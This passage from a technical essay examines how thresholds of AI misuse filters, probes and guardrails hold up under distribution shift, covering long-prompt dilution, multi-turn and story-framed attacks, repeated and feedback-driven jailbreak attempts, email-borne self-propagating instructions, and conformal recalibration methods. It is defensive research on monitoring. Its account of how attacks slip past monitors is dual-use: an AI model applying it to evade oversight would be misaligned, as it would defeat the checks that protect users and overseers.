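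We can work out how high the AUROC can be for a given detection rate. The ROC curve never falls as the FPR rises. If the filter catches a share D of attacks at an FPR of α, it catches at most D at any lower FPR and at most everything at any higher one. The area under the curve is therefore at most αD + (1 − α), or

AUROC ≤ 1 − α(1 − D).

A detector that catches nothing at an FPR of 5% can still have an AUROC as high as 0.95. If it catches nothing at an FPR of 1%, its AUROC can be as high as 0.99, so AUROC becomes less informative as the allowed FPR gets smaller.

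When many attack scores are just below the threshold, moving it slightly has a large effect on how many attacks the classifier catches. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a false positive rate (FPR) of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. With 1,000 calibration prompts, the true FPR varies by about 0.7 percentage points by chance, which could noticeably change how many of these attacks get through.

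The original SAA prompts all contained the same harmful request with different suffixes, so the 500 prompts were much weaker evidence than 500 separate attacks would be. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 different requests in the same format. MTK caught 11.2% of them on Llama 2, 0.7% on Llama 3 and 1.8% on Vicuna, so the gap was not limited to one request.

Other detectors had gaps like MTK's. Excluding the perplexity baseline, 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model caught less than 20% of the prompts in at least one attack family on which their AUROC was at least 0.85. The count includes only families with 50 or more prompts.

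With a false-positive budget of 1%, the best model-internal detector, the linear probe on Llama 3, caught an average of 41.6% of attacks. MTK had the highest average AUROC on that model, 0.962, but caught only 17.4%. On Llama 2, the perplexity baseline caught 17.1% of attacks and MTK caught 12.5%, even though MTK flagged more benign prompts. The baseline's average AUROC there was 0.574, close to chance, compared with 0.935 for MTK. The baseline caught every SAA prompt because these prompts contain odd characters that are hard to predict and that ordinary users rarely type. These detection rates are rough, since a 1% threshold rests on about ten calibration prompts and an FPR of 1% on 500 test prompts is only five flags.

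Detection also depended on the reference prompts in MTK's bank. With the random seed in the released code, MTK caught all SAA prompts on Mistral, but the median over 50 seeds was 30%. On Llama 3, replacing 200 of the malicious reference prompts with SAA-like ones raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100% and lowered average detection of the other attack families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same replacement lowered both detection of SAA and the average for the other families, which fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. The researchers reset the threshold after each replacement, so a filter can keep the same nominal FPR while the attacks it catches change substantially.

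### New tasks for a guardrail that looks for copied text

Benign traffic can also change because the same users ask for something new. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested this on DonkeyRail, a guardrail for AI agents that handle email. An attacker can hide an instruction in an email telling an agent to repeat that instruction in its reply, passing it to the next agent. DonkeyRail checks for this by measuring how much text a reply shares with the emails the agent has retrieved.

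Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, each wrote 192 legitimate replies for calibration and 192 for testing. The tasks were divided equally among simple acknowledgments, exact quotations, paraphrases and template reuse. The calibration and test sets had the same four task types but different request wordings and source email formats.

Xiao set each model's threshold just above the fourth-highest calibration score, which allows at most three false alarms in 192. Neither model had any false alarms in calibration, so the top four scores must have been tied. The guardrail flagged 15 of Luna's test replies (7.8%) and 69 of Sol's (35.9%).

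If the 192 calibration replies were independent, the binomial formula would have given an upper bound of about 4% on the FPR, with 95% confidence. But they came from only 24 request wordings. If all replies to the same wording scored alike, there would effectively be only 24 examples, and the lowest possible bound would be about 12%. Luna's result is compatible with a 12% bound, but Sol's is far above it.

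Sol probably triggered more alarms because it completed 93 of the 96 quotation and template tasks in the test set, while Luna completed 30. A correct quotation copies the source, and copying is what DonkeyRail detects.

In an earlier run, the calibration and test replies came from the same request wordings and differed only in the emails' contents. The calibrated threshold produced no false alarms on those test replies. The later run changed both the wordings and the email formats, so it can't show which change caused the failure.

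The guardrail also missed almost every harmful reply at the stricter threshold. Nineteen of Luna's replies to attack emails contained a working instruction that two further agents then followed. DonkeyRail caught 11 of these replies at its default threshold and one at the calibrated threshold.

### A threshold that held at Anthropic

Anthropic had better results with its filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. The first is their own version of the company's first-generation filter, which checks prompts and answers separately. The second is an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt. The third puts a smaller classifier in front of an exchange classifier to reduce computation, and the fourth is the combination of probe and guard for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

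| System | Calibration on WildChat | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | 0.1% refusals | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 0.1% refusals | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.1% flags for the second classifier alone | 0.036% |
| Probe and guard | none given | 0.050% |

In the third system, only exchanges flagged by the first classifier reach the second, so the pair can't have refused more than 0.1% of WildChat. The developers chose the first classifier's threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks from internal tests. For the probe and guard, the paper gives only the production figure, so readers can't tell from it whether a threshold carried over from calibration prompts to production.

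The other three systems all refused less in production than on WildChat. But a refusal rate is not an FPR, because it also counts correct refusals:

refusal rate = π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR.

If 500 queries in a million were harmful and the filter refused exactly those, the refusal rate would be 0.05% and the FPR would be zero. But the refusal rate, like any overall flag rate, is normally an upper limit on the FPR, so the production figures support the claim that the filters refused few benign queries. The refusal rate doesn't measure misses, which Anthropic tested separately by paying people to attack the systems.

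Anthropic's announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the proportion of all queries refused. The announcement also calls it an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. That older figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much the filter increased the refusal rate on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. An increase of 0.38 percentage points is about 19 of those conversations, and a rate per conversation isn't directly comparable with a rate per query. In the table, the refusal rate falls by about a third, from 0.073% for the first-generation system to 0.050%. Even that comparison is inexact, because the systems protected different Claude models.

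The original filter's threshold had also worked on real users' prompts. Sharma and colleagues picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while increasing the FPR by at most 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations. They also set limits of 5% on single WildChat prompts and 5 points on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The increase on Claude.ai was 0.38 points, below the tightest of these limits.

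In relative terms, Anthropic's rates did change. The exchange classifier's refusal rate in production was little more than a third of its rate on WildChat. That change is about as large as some of the failures above, but in the opposite direction. WildChat may contain more benign prompts that look dangerous, or simply more harmful ones. If the FPR itself fell that much, the classifier could probably have caught more attacks without exceeding its false-positive budget.

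Several differences could explain why these thresholds held and the Dolly ones didn't. WildChat consists of real people's prompts, although Karne's results show that this isn't enough by itself. Anthropic's filters cover a narrow subject, and most users never ask about anything close to it. MTK treats any departure from its benign examples as suspicious, and real users' prompts differ from tidy instructions in many harmless ways. Anthropic also trained its classifiers on large sets of harmless and harmful examples, while MTK's bank has 1,600 prompts. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

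Anthropic could also measure the flag rate on its own users' queries instead of relying on WildChat. It tested the probe and guard for a month in a shadow deployment, in which a filter scores real exchanges without blocking any.

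## When prompts take new forms or are written to evade the filter

A threshold can also fail when prompts get longer, spread over several turns or take the form of a story. Kramár and colleagues tested their cyber probes on all three changes. They set the thresholds on short prompts, using the weighted error described earlier, and left them unchanged for the tests.

Their long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. To make the benign ones, the team added open-source code on related subjects before or after real coding requests. For the attacks, they put a harmful request at the start of the code, at the end, or just before the last repository.

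| Probe | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean of all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Same training, MultiMax pooling | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
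| Attention-weighted average, trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |

An operator who saw only the results on short prompts could not have predicted which of these probes would miss nearly every long attack and which would flag most long benign prompts.

### How pooling makes scores depend on length

The linear probe averages its token scores. Suppose the tokens of a harmful request score 5 and ordinary code tokens score −3. A 50-token request scores 5 on its own, but surrounding it with 900,000 tokens of code lowers the mean to −2.9996, almost the same as the −3 for code alone. In a real model, later tokens also carry some trace of the request, so the code dilutes the score less than this.

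An attention probe takes a weighted average across tokens, using learned weights that are larger for the tokens most relevant to the decision. The weights add up to one, so hundreds of thousands of tokens with tiny weights can together outweigh a few with large ones. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks.

MultiMax pooling has the opposite problem. The probe has several heads, each of which gives every token a value. It takes each head's highest value and adds these together, so a short harmful request can't be diluted. But a longer text gives each head more chances to find a high value somewhere. If each benign token independently has a small chance ε of pushing the prompt over the threshold, the filter flags a benign prompt of n tokens with probability

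1 − (1 − ε)^n.

If each token had the same independent chance of triggering a flag, a probe that flags 1.1% of benign 1,000-token prompts would flag nearly all benign 900,000-token prompts. The real 20-head probe flagged 82%, probably in part because tokens in the same codebase are far from independent.

The second and third rows of the table show how much of this comes from pooling. Both probes were trained with attention-weighted averaging, but the one in the third row used MultiMax pooling to score the test prompts. It missed none of the long attacks, but its FPR on long prompts was 44%, compared with zero for the other probe.

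The selected probe scores a prompt by its highest ten-token average, so code far from those tokens can't dilute the score. A single odd token also usually affects the score less than it would under MultiMax. The false positive rate still rose from 0.7% to 1.2%, but the 1.2% represents only ten flags in 812 long prompts, so some of the rise could be chance. Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved most of the problem, at 22 times the training cost.

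A monitor that acts on the highest score in a session is more likely to raise a false alarm in longer sessions. The cyberattack monitor in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* scores every token, so its developers at Reflection AI set its thresholds by the share of whole benign sessions it flagged. With the limit set at 5% of difficult benign sessions, it flagged 5.4% of similar test sessions. It flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, some as long as a million tokens, so the false alarm rate evidently depended on the kind of work as well as the length.

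### Shifted scores and overlapping scores

If length shifts benign and harmful scores by the same amount, a separate threshold for long prompts fixes the problem. Suppose long prompts in the running example score 2 points higher in both classes. At the old threshold of 2.27, the FPR on long prompts rises from 1.2% to 39%. Raising their threshold to 4.27 restores both old error rates exactly.

The 20-head MultiMax probe seems to be partly in this position, since no single threshold suited both long and short prompts. When Kramár and colleagues set a stricter threshold by giving misses a lower weight, the probe's false positive rate on long prompts fell from 82% to 23%, and it still missed fewer than 1% of long attacks. But on short prompts, the same change raised the share of published jailbreaks it missed from 8% to 57%.

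Dilution does more damage because it brings the two classes' scores closer together, which a new threshold can't fix. Suppose the mean score of harmful prompts in the running example falls from 3 to 0.1, while the mean for benign prompts stays at 0. At any threshold, the share of harmful prompts the filter flags is then at most 4 percentage points higher than the share of benign prompts it flags. With r = 1,000, the threshold with the lowest expected cost would be about 23, and the filter would flag practically nothing.

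Conversations and stories also produced overlap. The multi-turn attacks began with harmless or ambiguous questions and became openly malicious over several turns. The selected probe missed 26% of them, compared with 9% of short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro created the stories by working each short attack into a narrative, and another model checked that the answer was at least as harmful as an unprotected model's answer to the original request. The selected probe missed 42% of the stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classifies the text directly, missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the stories, so the difficulty isn't limited to probes.

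The attention probe with MultiMax pooling missed only 3% of the multi-turn attacks and 4% of the stories. But it also flagged 70% of benign multi-turn conversations about security, so its miss rates were low largely because it flagged almost everything that resembled an attack.

### When an opponent chooses the prompts

Ordinary users paste long documents into a chatbot because they want help with them, so they have no reason to change their prompts again once the operator has measured the new error rates and corrected for them. But an attacker who learns that a filter misses harmful requests in long documents can make every request long, and can look for another gap when the operator closes that one.

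This is a problem for any certified miss rate. The argument has four premises:

1. A certified miss rate applies to new attacks that are exchangeable with the attacks in the calibration set.
2. Attackers can tell whether the filter blocked a prompt.
3. They can use this to write later prompts that resemble the ones that got through.
4. There are harmful prompts that the classifier misses, and attackers can find some of them.

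If all four are true, an attacker's later prompts are not exchangeable with the calibration attacks, and the certified rate does not limit how many of them get through. For example, if a filter has a true miss rate of 5% on the calibration distribution, an attacker who sends only prompts from that 5% gets every one of them through. The bounds on distribution shift allow for this. The shift has a total variation distance of 95% and makes the missed prompts 20 times as common, so the upper limit on the miss rate is 100% by either measure (5% + 95%, or 20 × 5%).

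Feedback does not always help attackers. Kramár and colleagues gave an automated attacker ten turns per request and told it after each turn whether it had got past the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. Across 100 requests, this worked less well than repeating the first attempt independently would have. More recent automated attackers seem to make better use of feedback. Reflection AI built one that can follow up on partial progress and return to an earlier point in a conversation. It broke the defences of the company's Beam model on 84 of 100 harmful objectives within 256 queries each, compared with 54 for the older rewriting method PAIR.

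The usual reply to the argument is that a company can monitor accounts as well as prompts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that logs every blocked request and suspends, then bans, accounts that keep making suspicious requests. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to get new accounts. These measures give attackers fewer attempts to learn from, which weakens premises 3 and 4.

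Suppose the company bans an account after three flagged prompts. At a 5% miss rate with independent attempts, an attacker has a 14% chance per account of getting a prompt through before the ban, and would need seven accounts to make 20 tries. Rate limits have a similar effect by spreading the tries over more time.

The ban rule can also ban innocent users. With an FPR of 0.1% and independent errors, someone who sends 3,000 benign prompts has a 58% chance of being flagged at least three times. The company would need to count only recent flags or have a person review the account before banning it.

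Account monitoring doesn't make the attacks exchangeable again. Attackers can share or buy jailbreaks, so an attacker may need only one try. Clymer and colleagues therefore have their developer pay for reported jailbreaks, buy others on black markets and update its models daily. They acknowledge that the approach is hard to justify when a few requests can do serious harm.

### Twenty tries at a 5% miss rate

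Even an attacker who learns nothing benefits from trying again. If the miss rate is m and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − m)^k.

With m = 5% and k = 20, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The same formula applies to false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that a monitor with a 5% false positive rate has a 64% chance of raising an alarm if it makes 20 independent checks during a harmless task.

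Repetition also works against a model's own refusals. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2. A Qwen3 model acting as judge found no successful answers with one attempt per request, but with 100 attempts it found at least one for half of the requests. Some of this increase may come from judging errors, because the judge had 100 chances per request to mistake a failure for a success.

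Independence is a strong assumption. Without it, a 5% miss rate on each of 20 attempts implies only that the chance of at least one success is between 5% and 100%, by the same reasoning that Gao uses for false alarms. Three departures from independence matter most for a filter:

- A deterministic classifier gives an identical prompt the same score every time, so resending it unchanged achieves nothing. If the filter breaks ties at random, resending can work, and Kramár and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid random decisions.
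- Some requests are harder to get through than others. If half of them have a 10% chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average is still 5%, but only 44% get through within 20 attempts.
- Attackers who learn from failures improve their chances as they go, so they can do better than 64%.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the second pattern in data from repeated jailbreak attempts on several leading models. For any one prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average success rate across prompts rises more slowly, because a few prompts have a very low chance of succeeding on each attempt. An operator who puts the average miss rate into the formula will therefore overestimate the share of requests that eventually get through,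 provided the attackers aren't learning.

### What repetition does to the cost of a miss

The cost rule counts each miss as a separate loss, but an attacker may need only one success. Suppose an attacker has 20 independent tries, each with a 5% chance of getting past the filter. The first success does 1,000 units of damage, and later ones add nothing. If the filter blocks the first try, there is a 62% chance that at least one of the other 19 gets through, so the block prevents about 377 units of expected damage. If a false positive does 1 unit of damage, r for that prompt is 377 instead of 1,000. With 100 tries, r would be about 6.

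It doesn't follow that the operator should raise the threshold. That calculation changes the decision on one prompt and leaves the miss rate on all the others at 5%, whereas a new threshold changes the miss rate on every try. The effect of lowering the miss rate is very uneven:

| Miss rate | Chance of a success in 20 tries | Chance of a success in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 4% | 56% | 98.3% |
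| 0.05% | 1% | 5% |

Against someone with 100 tries, reducing the miss rate from 5% to 4% achieves almost nothing, but reducing it to 0.05% stops most attacks. Expected damage is no longer proportional to the miss rate, so it can't be calculated from a single cost per miss. If one flag leads to a ban that ends the attacker's access for good, blocking the first try prevents the full 1,000 units, and r returns to 1,000.

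Other kinds of misuse require many answers. If a classifier missed 5% of harmful requests and its misses were independent, an attacker who needed eight answers and had one try at each would get all eight about four times in 100 billion. The main danger is then a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most requests in a subject, because it makes the misses happen together.

### What evaluators measure instead

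Because no fixed set of attacks represents what an attacker will try, Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the effort needed to evade the safeguards. Skilled testers try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they get as the time they spend on evasion increases. In the main test, a ban adds time to the tester's score instead of ending the test. A separate team estimates how long it takes to get a new account.

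The developer then estimates how much this delay reduces harm. Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and could get them from an unprotected model in 10 days. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success after 40 days, and some attackers would give up before then. This method doesn't assume that attacks are exchangeable, but it makes other assumptions that the developer would have to defend by judgement, such as that the testers are more capable than the attackers and that the requests are representative.

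Another measure is the share of harmful behaviours for which at least one attack still works. Reflection AI replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam and counted those its monitor failed to flag by the end of the successful turn. The monitor flagged about 93% of them, reducing unflagged successes from 8.27% of all attempts to 0.56%. But 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours still had at least one unflagged success, down from 77 before monitoring. The number of behaviours is more relevant for an attacker who can keep trying, and 16 may be an underestimate because the attacks came from a system that received no feedback from the monitor.

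Anthropic paid people to attack its production filter, which combines probe and guard. Cunningham and colleagues report one "high-risk vulnerability" in about 198,000 attempts and an estimated 1,736 hours of work. To count, an attack had to get answers to more than five of eight target questions, each at least half as good as the answer from a model without safeguards. Language models scored the answers using a scoring guide.

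One in 198,000 is not a miss rate, because the numerator counts techniques, and a single technique can get many harmful prompts past the filter. The numerator also leaves out attacks that got answers to five questions or fewer. The denominator counts every query from participants whose queries the classifier refused more than 5% of the time, which could include harmless tests and small variations on one idea. Attempts averaged about 114 an hour, far too many for each to be a separately designed attack.

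The result shows how hard the filter was for these testers to break under these conditions. Offered rewards of up to $35,000, they found one serious vulnerability, which took 30 hours to develop, and no technique that answered all eight questions at the required level. The result is weaker evidence that the new filter is better than the old one. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on the first-generation system, a rate nearly four times as high. But if both systems had the same underlying rate and the discoveries were independent, the newer one would still have about a 15% chance of doing at least this well. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between the two campaigns.

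The result also depends on who is attacking. Nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's earlier filter, which used two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the programme found some with considerable effort and automated tools.

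## Restoring a guarantee after a change

An operator who learns that traffic has changed can often choose a new threshold without training a new classifier. Some methods need only the scores of live prompts, while others need labels. Each method replaces the failed assumption with a new one, which may also fail.

### Re-estimating the base rate

If the base rate has changed but the distribution within each class has not, the likelihood-ratio rule needs only a new value of π, which the operator can estimate from unlabelled scores.

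Black-box shift estimation does this with the share of live prompts that the filter flags. If that share is q, rearranging the earlier formula for the refusal rate gives

π = (q − FPR)/(1 − FNR − FPR).

Both error rates come from the old calibration set.

The expectation-maximisation method of Saerens and colleagues uses all the scores, not just the share above a threshold. It starts from a guess at π and repeats two steps:

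1. Calculate each live prompt's probability of being harmful, using Bayes' rule and the current guess.
2. Take the average of these probabilities as the new guess.

If misuse in the running example becomes ten times as common and the operator starts from the old value of 0.01%, the first round gives an estimate of about 0.018%. With enough data, later estimates approach the true value of 0.1%. Using 0.1% in the threshold formula for r = 1,000 lowers the threshold from 2.27 to 1.50.

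These estimates are fragile when misuse is rare. At a threshold of 2.27, the filter flags 1.18% of traffic before the tenfold rise in misuse and 1.24% after it. A rise of 0.07 percentage points in the FPR would increase the share of flagged traffic by about the same amount.

The correction makes the filter flag far more benign prompts if those prompts have changed instead. Suppose benign scores rise by 0.5, as in the earlier example. The filter now flags 3.9% of traffic. Black-box shift estimation attributes the whole increase to misuse and estimates the base rate at 3.6%, when it is still 0.01%. The threshold for that estimate is 0.30, which would flag 58% of benign prompts. The operator should have raised the threshold to 2.67.

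### A threshold for every base rate

An operator who trusts no estimate of π could choose the threshold with the lowest cost at the worst possible base rate. With one false positive as the unit, the expected cost per prompt is π × r × FNR + (1 − π) × FPR. This is a weighted average of r × FNR and FPR, so its worst value is whichever of the two is larger. The threshold with the best worst case makes them equal:

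r × FNR = FPR.

In the running example with r = 1,000, this happens at a threshold of −0.24. The filter then misses 0.06% of attacks and flags about 60% of benign prompts. The expected cost is about 595,000 units per million prompts at every base rate. At the actual base rate of 0.01%, that is 17 times the lowest possible cost and six times the cost of having no filter. This threshold would minimize the expected cost if about 16% of prompts were harmful.

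A believable upper limit on π makes the approach much more reasonable. If the operator is sure that misuse never exceeds 0.1% of traffic, the worst-case threshold is 1.50. At the actual base rate, that threshold costs 73,500 units, about twice the minimum.

### Weighting old prompts to match new traffic

If familiar kinds of prompt appear in new proportions, the operator can reweight the calibration set to match. The weight of a prompt x is the density ratio w(x), which is how common the prompt is in the new traffic divided by how common it was in the old. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use these weights in place of the equal weights of ordinary conformal calibration. For an FPR cap, the calibration set contains only benign prompts, and the threshold for a new prompt x is the lowest score t for which

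[w(x) + weight of calibration prompts scoring above t] / [w(x) + weight of all calibration prompts] ≤ α.

If the density ratio is correct, the average FPR on the new traffic is at most α. The method needs no new labels because live traffic is almost entirely benign, so the ratio can be estimated from a large sample of it.

Suppose 10,000 benign calibration prompts include 100 security questions, and security questions then grow from 1% to 3% of benign traffic. Each security question gets a weight of 3, and every other prompt gets 0.98. With a budget of 0.1%, the ordinary conformal threshold has nine calibration prompts above it. If the highest-scoring prompts are all security questions, the weighted threshold has only two or three above it, so it depends much more on which few prompts happened to be sampled.

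Researchers often describe this loss with the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

The formula gives about 9,600 here, which suggests that the calibration set as a whole has lost almost nothing. But a threshold for a tight budget depends on the few highest-scoring prompts, and the formula doesn't measure the loss among those separately.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested their method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, repeating the experiment 5,000 times. The target was for the prediction intervals to contain the true value 90% of the time. After the researchers changed the mix of test examples, ordinary intervals contained it 82.2% of the time and weighted ones 90.8%. The weighted results varied more between repetitions because weighting reduced the effective sample size. The researchers knew the exact density ratio because they had created the change, whereas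 a filter's operator would have to estimate it.

Like the ordinary conformal guarantee, this one holds only on average over calibration samples, so certifying one particular threshold requires a stricter level. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the density ratio is about 21 for one group and 0.99 for everything else. Bounds that scale with the largest ratio treat the calibration set as 21 times smaller, so 10,000 prompts count as about 476, fewer than the 2,995 needed to certify a 0.1% cap at 95% confidence.

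Estimating the ratio can fail without any visible sign. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) estimated it for four classifiers by fitting a logistic regression to tell old prompts from new ones using each classifier's internal representations, and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10. For three of the classifiers, the regression separated the two groups perfectly, so every calibration prompt got the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the correction did almost nothing, yet the effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would normally be reassuring.

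Perfect separation can mean that none of the old prompts resemble the new ones, and then no weighting could help. But it can also happen because the data has more dimensions than examples. When Leong split one classifier's unchanged prompts at random into "old" and "new", 30% of the weights still fell to the minimum.

With the representations compressed to 32 dimensions, the share of Llama Guard's prediction sets that contained the right label rose from 55.5% to 88.5% on a set of public jailbreaks, against a target of 90%. At 128 dimensions the weights collapsed again. As Leong points out, the calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the test changed the labels as well as the mix of prompts. The results show how the weights can fail, but they are poor evidence of how well the method would work after an ordinary change in traffic.

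### Adjusting the threshold as traffic drifts

Reweighting handles one change at a time. For traffic that keeps changing, Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the level after every example:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t).

Here α is the target error rate, α_t is the level used to set the threshold for example t, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. For an FPR cap, the examples are benign prompts and an error is a false positive. Each false positive lowers α_t, which raises the threshold. Each benign prompt that isn't flagged lowers the threshold slightly.

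Over any sequence of T examples, the error rate differs from α by at most

(max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(Tγ).

This holds for any data. If α_t falls below zero, the filter flags nothing, so it produces no false positives and α_t rises again. If α_t goes above one, the filter flags everything and α_t falls. So α_t stays between −γ and 1 + γ, which limits the surplus of errors that can build up.

Gibbs and Candès tried the method on stock market volatility with a 10% target error rate and γ = 0.005. A fixed level failed badly on some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method performed well on all 12 stocks they examined.

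That step size, γ = 0.005, is far too large for a filter with a target false positive rate of 0.1%. A single false positive would take α_t from 0.1% to −0.4%, and the filter would then let every prompt through, including attacks, until about 800 more benign prompts had arrived. A step size of 0.0001 largely avoids this but weakens the guarantee, because the bound then takes about 10 million benign prompts to come within 0.1 percentage points of the target, compared with about 200,000 for γ = 0.005.

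A filter with a good long-run average error rate can still have bad weeks. If traffic is steady, a filter that wrongly flags 5.2% of benign prompts in one week and none in the other 51 averages exactly 0.1% for the year. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds for short periods even when the size of the shift is unknown, but they require the distribution of scores to be sufficiently smooth.

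In *PromptShift-CRC*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) studied a version for drifting prompts that gives more weight to past prompts resembling the current one. They proved that the long-run bound holds for any choice of weights, even useless ones, so meeting the target on average is no evidence that the weights are good. In tests on outputs from small language models, every online method met the target. Their method did about as well as a medium-length window of recent prompts, and an older method that combines several step sizes matched or beat theirs in most settings.

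Holding one error rate steady can also hide a decline in other aspects of performance. *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, a 2026 paper on monitoring question-answering systems, includes a test on questions with ten possible answers. When the questions shifted towards philosophy, an adaptive threshold produced sets of answers that left out the right one 10.7% of the time, close to its 10% target. But the sets contained 8.89 of the ten options on average, so they ruled out very little. A fixed threshold produced smaller sets, averaging 5.65 options, but left out the right answer 48.6% of the time. A misuse filter can't add options to its answer. If it keeps its FPR steady by raising the threshold, it misses more attacks, so an operator should watch the threshold as well as the FPR.

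Attackers could also exploit the update by sending many harmless prompts that look dangerous. These prompts cause false positives, which raise the threshold for everyone.

A monitor can be called "online" without adapting to drift. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor runs while the model is still writing, but its threshold is fixed on the assumption that new data are exchangeable with the calibration data. On mathematical problems, it caught wrong solutions after about half of their steps, earlier than the more complex monitors it was compared with.

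### Learning from randomly chosen labels

To use the adaptive update, the operator needs to know about every error. This is feasible for an FPR cap, because reviewers can label the flagged prompts and nearly all the others are benign. For a cap on misses, the operator would have to identify the harmful prompts that got through, which are the ones the filter failed to recognize.

Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, propose asking for labels at random. For each prompt, their system either makes its own decision, and never learns whether it was right, or sends the prompt to a person or a stronger model for a label. A label shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that prompt, including those not in use. The system then favours the thresholds with the best estimated record. With m candidate thresholds and T prompts, it asks for labels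 on a share T^(−1/3) of the prompts, and its expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln m) + 1)/T^(1/3).

Coverage here is the share of all prompts for which the system gives a set of possible labels that contains the right one. Prompts sent for labelling count as failures. The operator chooses the setting β.

Skalse and colleagues tested this with a small language model that sorts prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. They trained it on ordinary prompts, and it was 79% accurate on those and 59% accurate on versions rewritten to evade filters. On the 6,404 rewritten prompts, with β = 0.75 and 64 candidates, labels for about 5% of the prompts were enough to reach 72.1% coverage, with sets of about three labels on average.

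The formula guarantees only about 48% coverage for this test. Guaranteeing coverage within one percentage point of β would take about 130 million prompts and 260,000 labels. The guarantee also assumes that the whole sequence of prompts is fixed in advance, so it covers prompts written to fool the classifier but not prompts that attackers change after watching the filter's decisions.

### Combining old data with a small new sample

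If the operator has a few labelled examples from the new traffic, the old data may still help. Kalan and colleagues designed a two-stage procedure that uses the old data without assuming they are relevant. It chooses among candidate classifiers, which could be a single classifier set at different thresholds.

In the first stage, the procedure keeps the candidates that meet the cap within a margin on the new sample and whose error rate in the other class is close to the lowest. With a small sample, some candidates pass by luck, so the procedure also checks them on old examples of the capped class. It finds the tightest cap, no lower than α, that at least one of them meets on the old data, and rejects the candidates that don't. This cap can be looser than α because the same classifier may have a different error rate on the old data.

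The second stage looks for a remaining candidate whose error rate in the uncapped class is close to the lowest on both the old and the new data. If there is one, the procedure uses it. Otherwise, the old data are probably misleading, so the procedure picks the candidate that does best on the new sample.

Kalan and colleagues prove limits on how far the error rate for one class can exceed its cap and how far the rate for the other can exceed the best achievable rate. Each limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of new examples of that class. The limits are tighter when the old data are informative, and otherwise the procedure does about as well as using the new data alone.

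The researchers tested the procedure on forecasts of heavy rain, using data from one place to help with another. They had 40 new examples of each class and between 50 and 950 old ones, and they capped the error rate for one class at 10%. When the old data were informative, the procedure kept that error rate close to 10%. Training on the new data alone exceeded the cap by more and also gave a higher error rate for the other class. In a second dataset, the old data were misleading, and training on them alone gave a high error rate for the uncapped class. On this dataset, the procedure did about as well as training on the new data alone.

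These results are encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover such small samples. Its conditions require at least 21,000 new examples of the capped class for a 10% cap at 95% confidence, and more than 200 million for a 0.1% cap. An operator with a fixed classifier and 40 new benign prompts can still get a guarantee from the umbrella algorithm by setting the threshold at the highest of the 40 scores, which caps the FPR at 10% with more than 95% confidence.

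### Separate thresholds for separate risks

A threshold may hold up better after a change if it covers only one kind of content. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* tests this by setting a separate threshold for each role that a field can play in an AI agent's request. One role is "target", which includes the account that receives a payment. An attacker's hidden text should never set the target.

Target fields make up about 12% of all fields in the tests, so a 1% overall budget could allow attackers to control about 8% of them. With GPT-4o, violations got through in 10.5% of target fields under a 10% overall budget, and in none under role-specific thresholds.

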